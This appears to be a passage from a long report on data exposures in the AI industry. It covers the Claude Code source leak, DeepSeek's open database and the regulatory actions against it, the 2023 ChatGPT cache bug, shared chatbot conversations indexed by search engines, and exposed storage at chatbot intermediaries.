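Competitors could see how Anthropic had solved problems they were also working on. The harness had about 40 tools, each with its own permission rules, and a system for running several agents in parallel. It handled long-term memory by keeping a short index in the model's context and fetching fuller notes only when needed. The model treated these notes as hints to check.

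Rivals could also read about products that Anthropic had not announced. The code contained 44 switches for features that were finished but turned off. One, KAIROS, let Claude Code keep working in the background while the user was away. Another, ULTRAPLAN, gave a remote model up to 30 minutes to plan a difficult task. The code also included a virtual pet with 18 species. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) describes this roadmap as the main thing competitors learned, since outside developers had already reverse-engineered parts of the program.

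Some people thought the code was hardly a secret. One commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that anyone who installed Claude Code already had the compressed version, with the instructions to the model in plain text. In 2025, ghuntley described using a language model to turn the public package back into readable source code, in *Yes, Claude Code can decompile itself. Here's the source code*. So compression was already weak protection a year before the leak, and models have improved a lot since. But someone reconstructing the code has to guess at names and cannot recover comments, which often explain why programmers made a choice. InfoQ reasonably calls the full original a different level of exposure.

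The leak probably did more harm to defences that depended on secrecy, though such defences tend not to last anyway. The Hacker News reported that Claude Code could add fake tools to its requests to a model, so that a competitor who recorded the traffic to train its own model would collect bad data. A competitor who knows about the fakes can try to filter them out. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could study how Claude Code handles long sessions and design malicious instructions that would survive in them. Neither the report nor the warning is evidence that an attack has happened.

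The code also contained an "Undercover Mode" for when Claude Code contributes to public software projects, with instructions for the model not to mention Anthropic's internal code names, unreleased versions or Slack channels. The published code included such details.

### Copies, takedowns and fake copies

Anthropic withdrew the package from npm, but other people had already put the code on GitHub. Users made 82,000 forks (copies in their own accounts) of one repository, and Shou's post had more than 28 million views.

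Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the copies under US copyright law. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories before the request was narrowed to one repository and 96 forks, according to *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. The article objects that this procedure presumes infringement before any court has considered it. Takedowns work less well against new programs based on the leaked design. Developers soon started Claw-Code, a version in a different programming language, and it is harder to determine whether such a rewrite infringes copyright than whether a direct copy does.

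The security company Zscaler found GitHub repositories that claimed to offer the leaked code but installed programs that steal data. Separately, someone had registered five package names that appeared in the code. A researcher warned that attackers do this to prepare to infect people who try to build the program, but The Hacker News later added that Anthropic had apparently reserved the names itself to keep attackers from using them.

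### Had it happened before?

Nolan and Axios report that Claude Code's source had already leaked once, in February 2025, when Anthropic released the first version. InfoQ adds that several versions in 2025 contained full source maps before Anthropic withdrew them.

Anthropic's takedown requests from the following month support part of this. In one, Anthropic (2025) asked GitHub to remove a copy of Claude Code, and GitHub applied the request to a network of 438 repositories. In the other, which covered 15 repositories and concerned a program called OpenAGI, Anthropic (2025) quotes OpenAGI's description of itself as "built from the TypeScript code extracted from the official Claude Code package".

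That detail suggests a source map, because a finished package normally contains JavaScript and a source map is the obvious way to get TypeScript out of it. But neither request mentions one, and a language model can also produce TypeScript from compressed code, as ghuntley's experiment showed. The requests therefore confirm only that copies of the code were circulating by March 2025, and the cause is known from press reports. InfoQ also says that the 2026 leak was "reportedly the third instance" of this kind of error. The evidence for a third instance is weaker, and the figure may come from counting two of the 2025 versions separately.

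The 2026 leak would be harder to excuse as a repeat within 14 months, because Anthropic already knew that its release process could publish the original code. Cherny's explanation suggests that part of the process still depended on someone remembering to do it correctly.

### Human error or a breach?

Anthropic called the Claude Code leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The company was right insofar as nobody gained unauthorised access. Shou and everyone after him downloaded a public package from a public registry.

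But whether an event counts as a breach is a poor guide to how much a company lost. Hacktron's researchers breached OpenAI's code repository but did not read the code. Anthropic published its code by mistake, with no intruder involved, and tens of thousands of people copied it. A competitor would have learned much more from Anthropic's mistake than from the OpenAI breach.

The European Union's reporting duty also covers accidental disclosures of personal data, so Anthropic's statement that the leak exposed no customer data matters more to its legal position than the lack of a hacker.

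"Human error" is an accurate but incomplete explanation. Cherny wrote that such a mistake is "never an individual's fault" and blamed the process, the culture or the infrastructure. People forget to mark a file private or to exclude it from a package, and a company that publishes software every few days has many chances to make that mistake. The two exposures in March involved different systems, and no public evidence suggests that they had the same immediate cause. In both, though, one oversight was enough to make internal material public, and no later check caught it.

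### Why deleting a key does not remove it

A company can cancel a key it has published by mistake, which it cannot do with source code. Instead of cancelling the key, many programmers delete it from the file and assume this solves the problem.

Git, the system that GitHub is built on, stores a project as a series of saved versions so that programmers can trace errors and undo changes. If a programmer saves a settings file containing an API key to a public repository on Monday and deletes the key on Tuesday, anyone can still open Monday's version and read the key.

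The programmer can rewrite the history to remove the key, but copies that other people have already made will still contain it. Automated programs also search public code for keys, so a thief may have the key before its owner notices the mistake. The same problem affects Hugging Face, which stores its models and datasets in Git repositories too. Keys left on public web pages can also end up in the data that companies collect to train models.

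The safe course is to cancel an exposed key before cleaning up the file, so that any copies of the key stop working. Microsoft disabled its exposed storage link on 24 June 2023 and replaced it on GitHub 13 days later.

Scanners can shorten the time a key stays exposed. GitHub checks changes to public code for passwords and keys, and Microsoft supplies the check for SAS tokens. Before the Wiz report, that check flagged links to obviously sensitive material, such as disk images and private encryption keys. A link in a research project that appeared to lead to image-recognition models looked harmless by comparison. Microsoft has since extended the check to any token that grants too much access or lasts too long, regardless of what it appears to open.

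## DeepSeek's open database and the scrutiny that followed

In January 2025 the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek left a database containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet. The security company Wiz, which had found Microsoft's exposed files in 2023, reported the problem, and DeepSeek closed the database. Several governments have since restricted DeepSeek's products, but mainly because of where the company sends and stores data.

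### How Wiz found the database

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou. That January it released R1, a model that works through a problem before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, reportedly at a fraction of the cost. By the end of the month DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). The company then had to pause new sign-ups, and on 28 January it blamed a "large-scale malicious attack", according to Nolan's *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* (2025).

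Wiz wanted to see how secure the suddenly popular company looked from outside. Its researchers listed DeepSeek's subdomains, the separate addresses under deepseek.com, and found about 30 that anyone could reach. Most were harmless, such as the chatbot, a status page and developer documentation. But two also accepted connections of a kind that ordinary websites don't use, and both led to a database that required no password. Wiz said it found the database within minutes.

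The database ran on ClickHouse, an open-source program for searching large amounts of data. ClickHouse includes a web page where an administrator can type queries, and that page was open too. One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January. They included chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems.

Visitors had full control of the database. Depending on how DeepSeek had set it up, they might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz says it did not test this and only checked what the database contained. It alerted DeepSeek, which promptly took the database off the internet. Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

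### Why a log contains conversations

A log is a program's record of its own activity. Each line usually gives the time, the part of the service involved and what happened. A popular service produces too many lines for anyone to read, so companies collect them in a database. If a chatbot slows down at noon, an engineer can search the database for the component that started failing at 11:58.

A log can do this job without containing anyone's conversations. But a chat message reaches the company as part of a request, and a programmer investigating failed requests may have the program record each one in full. The log then contains whatever the user typed, along with any API key sent with it. Users cannot tell that this copy exists, and deleting a chat from their history may not delete it. DeepSeek's log fits this pattern, since its entries recorded requests to internal services.

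Engineers also tend to see a log database as a debugging tool, so they may guard it less carefully than the customer account database, though in DeepSeek's case the log database may have been more sensitive.

### What nobody outside DeepSeek knows

DeepSeek has not said how long the database was open, and the log does not establish it. The earliest surviving entry is from 6 January, but the company may have been deleting older entries on a schedule, or it may have opened the database to the internet after that date.

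It is also unclear who else read the data. Wiz found the database quickly using ordinary methods, so other people scanning the internet could easily have found it too. DeepSeek may have records of who connected, but it has not published any.

The cause is uncertain as well. ClickHouse refuses outside connections by default, according to its chief executive, so someone must have changed a setting. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks* mentions an X user's theory that whoever attacked DeepSeek that week also tampered with the database. No evidence has emerged for this, and a simpler explanation is that an engineer changed the setting to make the logs easier to access.

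Some accounts exaggerate the number of people affected. Trend Micro's *What Is DeepSeek AI?* (2025) describes the data as belonging to more than a million users, but Wiz counted a million log lines and gave no figure for users. A user can generate many log lines in a single conversation, and many of the lines don't contain conversations.

### Flaws in the app

The open database is good evidence that DeepSeek was careless about security, and tests of its iPhone app add to that evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote in 2026 that security research had found "multiple critical vulnerabilities" in the app, citing among its sources an analysis by NowSecure, a company that tests mobile apps. Such a test covers only one version of an app, and the flaws it finds may not have been exploited.

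Critics often combine this charge with claims that DeepSeek transferred personal data unlawfully and that the Chinese state can read what its users type. These are separate charges, because a company could have excellent security and still transfer data unlawfully, or comply with privacy law and still be open to state access.

### Unlawful transfers

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission conducted the most thorough investigation of where the data went. It found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February 2025. DeepSeek had not asked for consent or mentioned the transfers in its privacy policy, according to RFA's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

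One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received information about users' devices and networks and the text of their prompts. DeepSeek replied that Volcano was a separate legal entity from ByteDance and that it used Volcano's services to fix security weaknesses and improve the product. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the commission answered that DeepSeek did not need to send whole prompts for those purposes. DeepSeek had stopped sending them on 10 April.

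The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users. That figure looks like 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, which would count each person who used the app daily 30 times. The real number of users is probably much lower.

DeepSeek admitted early on that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law, and it suspended new downloads in the country from 15 February. During the inquiry it added an age check and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. In April the commission recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano and appoint a representative in South Korea. The company accepted some of the recommendations, published a privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

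DeepSeek was less cooperative in Italy. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, sent it questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejects this argument because the GDPR applies to any company that offers a service to people in the EU, and Italians who had already registered could still use DeepSeek through its website.

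The order required DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its grounds included an inadequate privacy policy, the lack of a representative in the EU, and DeepSeek's failure to answer the main questions. The Garante also treated the storage of data in China as a breach of the regulation's article on security. The order does not mention the open database, whose exposure Wiz had disclosed the day before.

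The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) focused on DeepSeek's transfers of user data to China. Under the GDPR, a company may send personal data outside the EU if the EU has formally recognised the destination's privacy protections as adequate, or if the company adds suitable safeguards. The EU has not recognised China's protections as adequate, and the commissioner, Meike Kamp, found that DeepSeek had not provided convincing evidence that its users' data had protection in China equivalent to the EU's.

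On 6 May 2025 Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, asked DeepSeek to meet these conditions, stop the transfers or withdraw its apps from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms. The two companies had to review the report promptly but could decide for themselves whether to block the app.

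### Access by the Chinese state

DeepSeek stores its users' data on servers in China, as its privacy policy states, and Chinese law gives the authorities broad powers to obtain data from companies. Officials could therefore obtain users' chats, which is a serious concern for a government department even if it has never happened.

Representative Gottheimer, a sponsor of a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, spoke of "deeply disturbing evidence" that the Chinese Communist Party was using it to steal Americans' data, according to LexBlog. RFA reported that in April 2025 a US House committee said DeepSeek sent American users' information to the party through systems connected to China Mobile, which the US government lists as a Chinese military company. A connection to China Mobile could give the Chinese state access to user data, but it does not prove that officials have read anyone's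 chats.

China's Foreign Ministry responded to the South Korean findings by saying that Beijing does not require companies to collect or store data illegally, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek faces South Korean scrutiny over unauthorised data transfers*. The main worry is about access that Chinese law allows, which the ministry's response does not address.

### The American bans

The US Commerce Department and Navy banned DeepSeek from government devices, and states including New York, Tennessee and Virginia took similar steps, according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). A law passed in December 2025 dealt with DeepSeek on the intelligence services' national security systems, according to Bot Mutiny.

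In 2026, DHS issued a broader ban, ordering civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had. It used a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, so it did not have to prove that DeepSeek had broken any privacy rule. The order became public only in October. Bot Mutiny dates it to 24 July, and *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) also places it in July, but *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) gives the date as 26 June.

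Woollacott (2026) reports in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the order also covers contractors who serve federal agencies. It does not restrict private use. Agencies can request an exception if, for example, removal would prevent them from doing essential work.

The ban is hardest to apply to other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". According to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), this could mean products that call a DeepSeek model, or any program written with DeepSeek's help. Agencies may also be using DeepSeek without knowing it, through services that choose a model host automatically.

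This clause also blurs the useful distinction between using DeepSeek's own service and running its models elsewhere. DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so an American company can run a DeepSeek model on its own computers without sending any prompts to China. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* reports that the chair of South Korea's privacy commission called companies' use of open-source models "something to be encouraged" while the commission was still dealing with DeepSeek's app. DHS argues that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". That would justify testing them, but it is a weaker argument than the one about servers in China.

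China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security". The measures now stand as follows:

| Where | Measure | Legal ground | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order to stop processing data of people in Italy, January 2025 | GDPR | The order set no end date |
| South Korea | Suspension of new downloads, February 2025 | National privacy law | Ended in April 2025 |
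| Germany | Berlin's report to Apple and Google, June 2025 | GDPR and Digital Services Act | Berlin left any block to the two companies |
| Some US agencies and states | Bans on government devices | Their control over their own equipment | The 2026 order now binds the Commerce Department too, but not the Navy or the states |
| US civilian agencies | Ban on purchases and order to remove products, 2026 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | In force, with exceptions on request |

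### Were Western companies treated alike?

Privacy regulators had been strict with Western companies before DeepSeek became popular. Italy fined the American facial recognition company Clearview €20 million in 2022 and temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, according to datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*. South Korea's privacy commission had spent about five months inspecting six AI services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*.

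The American bans differ because they depend on DeepSeek's nationality. Johnson notes that some of the DHS's concerns about privacy and mass data collection could also apply to American models. Every hosted chatbot receives what its users type, and Microsoft and Anthropic have both left internal files open to the public. But an American agency can sue an American supplier or inspect its systems under a contract, and it has little hope of doing either with a company in Hangzhou. That is a reasonable ground for treating DeepSeek differently, even if it had never left a database open.

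Kamp could have fined DeepSeek but decided against it because she could not have enforced the penalty in China, according to The Edge Singapore (2025).

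## Chatbot conversations shown to strangers by a bug or a share link

People have also come across strangers' chatbot data by accident, unlike Wiz, which went looking for DeepSeek's database. In March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users other users' chat titles and billing details. In 2025 and 2026, people found hundreds of thousands of chatbot conversations on Google, which were there because users had pressed a "share" button that most people use to send a chat to someone they know.

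### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations in their own chat history. They may also have seen the first message of a conversation someone else had just started. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and explained later that week that the cause was a bug in redis-py, an open-source library its servers used to fetch information about users.

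ChatGPT needs some of this information for almost every request, and looking it up in the main database each time would be slow. OpenAI therefore keeps copies in a cache, a fast temporary store that runs on a program called Redis. The servers keep a pool of open connections to the cache. To handle a request, a server takes a connection from the pool, sends a query, reads the reply and returns the connection so that it can be used for someone else's request. Redis recommends sharing connections because opening a new one for every request wastes time.

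The answers come back in the order of the questions, so the server assumes that the next answer on a connection belongs to the question it has just asked. The bug broke that assumption. Suppose that two users, A and B, open their account pages a moment apart:

1. A's request borrows a connection and asks the cache for A's details.
2. Something cancels the request before the server reads the answer. A may have closed the page, for example.
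3. The library puts the connection back in the pool with A's answer still waiting on it.
4. B's request borrows the same connection and asks for B's details.
5. The server reads the first answer it finds, which is A's, and shows it to B.

Usually the leftover answer was the wrong type of data for B's request, so B got an error message and had to try again. But if A and B had asked for the same type of data, the answer looked valid and the server showed it to B.

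The bug exposed data only when a request was cancelled at the wrong moment, so it could easily have gone unnoticed for some time. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change to its servers that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests. OpenAI did not say what the change was. Each connection then had a small chance of returning someone else's data, and ChatGPT was handling many requests.

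### Billing details and the fix

The bug also affected subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. Between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m., a subscriber who opened the subscription page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI sent some subscription confirmation emails, which included the card type and last four digits, to the wrong people. The bug never exposed full card numbers.

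OpenAI estimated that strangers could have seen the details of 1.2% of the Plus subscribers who were active during those nine hours. It believed that the number whose details a stranger actually saw was "extremely low", but it didn't say how many people were in either group. It also said that a few emails might have gone to the wrong people before 20 March, though it had not confirmed any.

OpenAI sent the library's developers a fix and notified the affected subscribers. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This check matters more than the fix because it should catch a mismatch whatever the cause. OpenAI also searched its logs to make sure that users could see only their own messages, and restored all but a few hours of everyone's chat history.

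OpenAI wrote that the bug appeared only in the version of the library for clusters, which spread a cache over several machines. The official vulnerability entry, Launchpad's *CVE 2023-28859*, describes the problem more broadly and lists versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 as corrected. Other companies that used the library may therefore have had the same vulnerability. The library now closes a connection when someone cancels a command on it, so the next request cannot pick up a leftover answer.

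Italy's data protection authority cited the incident when it temporarily banned ChatGPT at the end of that month.

### Later reports of strangers' data

Since 2023, users have reported seeing other people's data in ChatGPT, but these reports are hard for outsiders to check. In January 2024 a user named Whiteside found unfamiliar conversations in his history, some containing passwords, and The Decoder reported that they seemed to come from several unrelated people. The incident resembled the 2023 bug, but OpenAI later told Ars Technica that someone had taken over Whiteside's account. If so, the chats came from whoever was using the account, and ChatGPT had not mixed up its users.

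One report is harder to interpret. In *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes using ChatGPT normally and getting an answer that contained a stranger's medical information. Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty programme. The reviewers first closed the report because they could not reproduce the problem, and they marked a follow-up as a duplicate. They later reopened the case and said an internal review had confirmed a technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the issue, gave it the highest severity rating and paid $2,000.

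The other possible explanation is that ChatGPT made the patient up. Language models readily invent names, dates and diagnoses that look real. Even specific and consistent details are therefore weak evidence of a leak, though Uzonyi argues that they should make a company suspect one. Asking the same question again doesn't help much either, because a rare leak would probably not recur and an invented patient might not reappear.

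OpenAI could settle the matter by searching its stored files and logs for the text that Uzonyi received. Uzonyi thinks it did something like this, but OpenAI has not said so. He writes in one part of his summary that OpenAI confirmed the data was another user's, and in another part that it did not. The second statement is closer to what OpenAI wrote, which was only that the answer "appeared to contain" sensitive information unrelated to the conversation.

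OpenAI has therefore confirmed a fault, but Uzonyi is the only source for the claim that a real patient's records reached a stranger. The fix and the reward make it less likely that the chatbot invented the records entirely, since OpenAI would have had little reason to pay for a report of an ordinary made-up answer. Uzonyi suggests two possible causes, a mix-up in a cache of recent prompts and a search that reached another user's uploaded files, but he had no access to OpenAI's systems and did not test either explanation.

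### How a shared chat reaches a search engine

Share links expose many more conversations than such bugs do, usually while the software is working as intended. When a user presses "share", the company puts a copy of the conversation on a separate web page. The page needs no password, but its address is too long and random to guess, so in practice only people with the link can find it.

Strangers can find a shared chat once a search engine has its address. Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and 'Bing'*, quoting Wired, explains that search engines don't discover new pages as soon as they appear. Usually the site's owner submits a list of addresses, or the search engine finds a link on a page it has already found. A program called a crawler then visits the address, and the search engine adds the page to its index, the catalogue it uses to answer searches. Anyone can then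 find the chat by searching for words in it, or bring up a long list of shared chats by searching only the part of the company's website where they are kept.

In 2023, shared chats from Google's Bard chatbot appeared in Google's search results. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) explained that Bard had offered to let "anyone with the link" see a chat, but Google had not correctly set "noindex", an instruction that keeps a page out of search results. Google corrected the mistake, but the same kind of problem affected three other companies from 2025.

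### ChatGPT's checkbox and Grok's button

In the summer of 2025, Fast Company found thousands of ChatGPT conversations by searching Google for part of the web address common to all shared chats. Fortune (2025) reported that the chats did not directly identify users, but several contained details that would help someone work out who they were. A later count came to almost 100,000 conversations.

These users had pressed "share" and also ticked a box to make the chat "discoverable", which OpenAI had warned them would make it visible in Google. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI had introduced the option quietly, to help people find useful conversations. Within days of the magazine's report, OpenAI removed the option and began asking search engines to delete the results. OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, wrote that the feature had made it too easy for people to share private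 things by accident.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, celebrated OpenAI's retreat in a post on X, and Grok's account claimed that Grok had no such feature. Three weeks later, *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (Martin, 2025) reported in Forbes that Google had, by its own estimate, indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. Pressing "share" put the chat on Grok's website and made it available to search engines, with no checkbox or warning.

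The Grok chats included medical and psychological questions and at least one password. Visitors could also open some of the images, spreadsheets and documents that users had uploaded. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had shared a summary of his blog posts with his team and learned from Forbes that it could be found on Google. X users had been warning about the problem since January. xAI did not reply to Forbes.

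Not everyone whose chat appeared on Google had made a mistake. Martin found marketers who published Grok chats to push their businesses up Google's results, and thought security testers had probably written some of the requests for bomb and drug recipes.

### Claude's links in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Google's search results included just under 600 conversations with Anthropic's Claude, as Martin (2025) reported in *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search*. Anthropic had not warned users that this could happen. Unlike xAI, it kept uploaded files private, although Claude's answers sometimes quoted from them. Anthropic said it blocked search engines' crawlers and that the chats were on Google only because users had posted the links publicly. One user told Forbes they had never posted their link. The recipient may have posted it, but Forbes did not establish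 how Google found it.

The results disappeared, but the problem came back in July 2026, when users of a Reddit forum about Claude found that a single search produced a long list of shared chats. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some contained names, addresses and keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Other journalists found medical material and files with the phone numbers of primary school children. The law firm Mishcon de Reya put the total at more than 200 chats but noted that nobody knew the full number.

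Search Engine Journal's *Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* explains how shared Claude chats could appear in Google results. Anthropic used two protections that conflicted. Its robots.txt file instructed crawlers not to open the shared chats, and the chats themselves carried a noindex instruction, which is meant to keep a page out of search results. A crawler that followed robots.txt never opened the page, so it never read the noindex instruction. If Google found the address elsewhere, it could still list the page without reading it, and anyone who clicked the result could read the chat.

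Wired had reported that the pages it sampled had no noindex instruction. Anthropic may have added one after the story broke, or Wired may have checked only the text of the page when the instruction was in the HTTP headers sent with it. Search Engine Journal could not determine which. Either way, robots.txt was the wrong tool for keeping the chats out of Google, and Anthropic was still relying on it ten months after the first incident.

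Anthropic gave much the same explanation as before, that a link becomes searchable only if someone posts it where search engines can see it. By Monday 27 July the chats no longer appeared in Google's results. But Axios reported in *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) that it could still find "artifacts", the documents and small apps that people make with Claude. These included business plans and a plan for a clinical trial, though Axios could not verify who had made them. Artifacts are in a different part of the site that robots.txt did not mention, and Mishcon de Reya found that Google was still listing some of them in August.

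### Meta AI's public feed

The Meta AI app, launched in April 2025, had a "Discover" feed that showed users' chats to other people. Meta promised that conversations were "not public unless you choose to share them to the feed".

Many users apparently did not understand that sharing a chat made it public. Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* (2025) describes people asking about their bowels and about a relative's liability for an employer's unpaid taxes. One man had added "keep this private" to his public posts. Users logged in with their Instagram or Facebook accounts, and a reporter for 404 Media could easily match almost all of the chats to real people. No one seems to have counted the accidental posts.

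In June Meta added a warning that posts were public, but it seemed to appear only the first time someone shared. Mozilla Foundation's *Meta* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures, says the company kept a mandatory warning screen only briefly. In September Meta replaced Discover with Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos. Meta's help pages now state that prompts are visible only to the user and that posted videos are public.

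| Product | What users saw when sharing | What others found | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025 | A checkbox to make the chat "discoverable", with a warning about Google | Almost 100,000 chats on Google | Removed the checkbox and asked search engines to delete results |
| Grok, 2025 | No warning | More than 370,000 chats, by Google's estimate | Did not answer Forbes |
| Claude, 2025 | No warning about search engines | Just under 600 chats, by Google's estimate | Said it already blocked crawlers; the results disappeared |
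| Claude, 2026 | "Anyone with the link" could view the chat | More than 200 chats; full number unknown | The chats left Google, but some artifacts stayed |
| Meta AI, 2025 | Several steps before posting, and a warning from June | Posts in a public feed; no count | Added a warning, then replaced the feed |

### User choice or design failure?

The companies that defended themselves all said that users had been in control. OpenAI said people had to opt in, Meta said posting took several steps, and Anthropic said nobody could find a link until someone shared it. Google's spokesperson said that publishers decide whether search engines list their pages.

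This defence fails for Grok, since users cannot choose something the company hasn't told them about. It is only slightly stronger for Claude. As TechSpot pointed out, the wording "anyone with the link" doesn't mention that a search engine may find the link and show it to everyone. Most people would reasonably take "anyone with the link" to mean the people they send it to.

OpenAI has the strongest defence, because its users ticked a box next to a warning. Yet Willison (2025) concluded that a "material volume" of them had published private chats by accident, and OpenAI gave much the same reason for removing the option. People often click through a dialog to get the link they want. The ethicist Carissa Véliz, quoted in Ars Technica's *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results*, objected to the experiment itself, arguing that technology companies try out invasive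 designs on the public and wait to see whether anyone complains.

The security expert Rachel Tobac argued that people do not expect a chatbot to have a social feed, as Meta's did. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as private may take "share" to mean saving the chat or sending it to a friend.

The evidence on what users understood is mostly indirect, because nobody has surveyed the people whose chats became public. In Exploding Topics' *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, about 53% of respondents did not know that prompts could appear in Meta's feed, but many of them may never have used the app. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) asked people what they thought of chatbot privacy controls. Those who discussed sharing tended to fear exposing themselves by accident, and one said the sharing control would make them less likely to use a chatbot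 for personal conversations. A sixth of the participants thought no control would really protect them.

In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) collected 100,342 shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini, and used a language model to look for private information. They found private information in 8% of the conversations. Most of it identified the user or gave a location, but about 3% of those conversations contained health information and another 3% contained access tokens or similar credentials. If the rate were the same for Grok, about 30,000 of its indexed chats would contain something private.

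Judging by the remaining 92%, most people seem to share sensibly. OpenAI explains that a ChatGPT link normally includes everything up to the point where the user created it, so a user may also share details they have forgotten. But Mollaeefar and colleagues found that 60% of the disclosures in longer chats came in the last quarter of the chat, so forgetfulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It seems more likely that many users knew what they were sharing but were wrong about who could read it. Mollaeefar and colleagues recommend that chatbots scan a conversation for private details and warn the user before creating a link, which would help with both mistakes.

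### Copies that stay online

Removing a shared chat from Google's search results leaves the chat itself online. When Nolan checked in July 2026, many of the Claude links still opened for anyone who had the address. Users can disable a link in Claude's settings, but they have to withdraw any artifacts from the same chat separately.

Even then, someone else may have a copy. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* (2025) reported that a researcher had found more than 130,000 shared conversations on the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves web pages so that people can read them after the originals have gone. OpenAI's request to Google didn't remove those copies, and a user who doesn't know that a copy exists is unlikely to ask the Archive to take it down.

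Researchers also keep copies of shared conversations. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected publicly shared chatbot conversations to study how people use these products, and said they would release the dataset publicly. Such work is useful, and Mollaeefar and colleagues relied on a similar collection for their study of private information. But if a user deletes the original link after other people have downloaded the dataset, the conversation remains in their copies.

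## Open databases behind chatbot, companion and AI-built apps

Many people use AI models through apps made by smaller companies, which keep their own copies of the conversations. Like DeepSeek, some of these companies have left their stored data open to the internet. The exposed data has included sexual conversations and what children said to a talking toy. Researchers have since found the same mistake in thousands of apps that people who can't program made with AI tools.

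### 302.ai and its customers' customers

In October 2026, Cybernews reported an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai. The company is an aggregator like OpenRouter, so it handles its customers' whole conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini.

An aggregator may keep chats and videos so that customers can reopen or download them later, and it needs a record of each request for billing. That record needs only the model, the time and the cost. According to Tech Times UK, 302.ai's chat logs stored these together with the prompt and the answer.

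Most of the 22.7 terabytes in the bucket was images, videos and audio. The bucket also held more than 26,000 zip files of conversation data, some of which included files that users had attached. Some chats contained dates of birth and home addresses, which users had probably typed in themselves.

Businesses had also built their own services on 302.ai. Cybernews found logs from one such service, a customer-support chatbot for a well-known maker of sex dolls. Shoppers who used it may never have heard of 302.ai, and they cannot tell from the report whether they were affected because Cybernews did not name the manufacturer.

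302.ai took the data offline after Cybernews contacted it. Cybernews saw no evidence that criminals had downloaded the files, but an outside researcher would not normally have the access records that would show this. Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental. Nobody has said how long the bucket was open or how many people the files concerned.

WotNot, an Indian company that helps businesses build chatbots, took much longer to close a similar bucket. SC Media's *Over 346K files exposed by WotNot's misconfigured cloud database* reports that Cybernews found the bucket in late August 2024 and that it stayed open until November. The files included passports, medical records and CVs.

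### Missing access rules

In a traditional app, the user's phone or browser sends a request to the company's server, which checks the user's identity and then fetches the data. Google's Firebase and its competitor Supabase let developers skip writing much of this server code by hosting a database that the app connects to directly. The database then controls who may read what, using rules that the developer sets.

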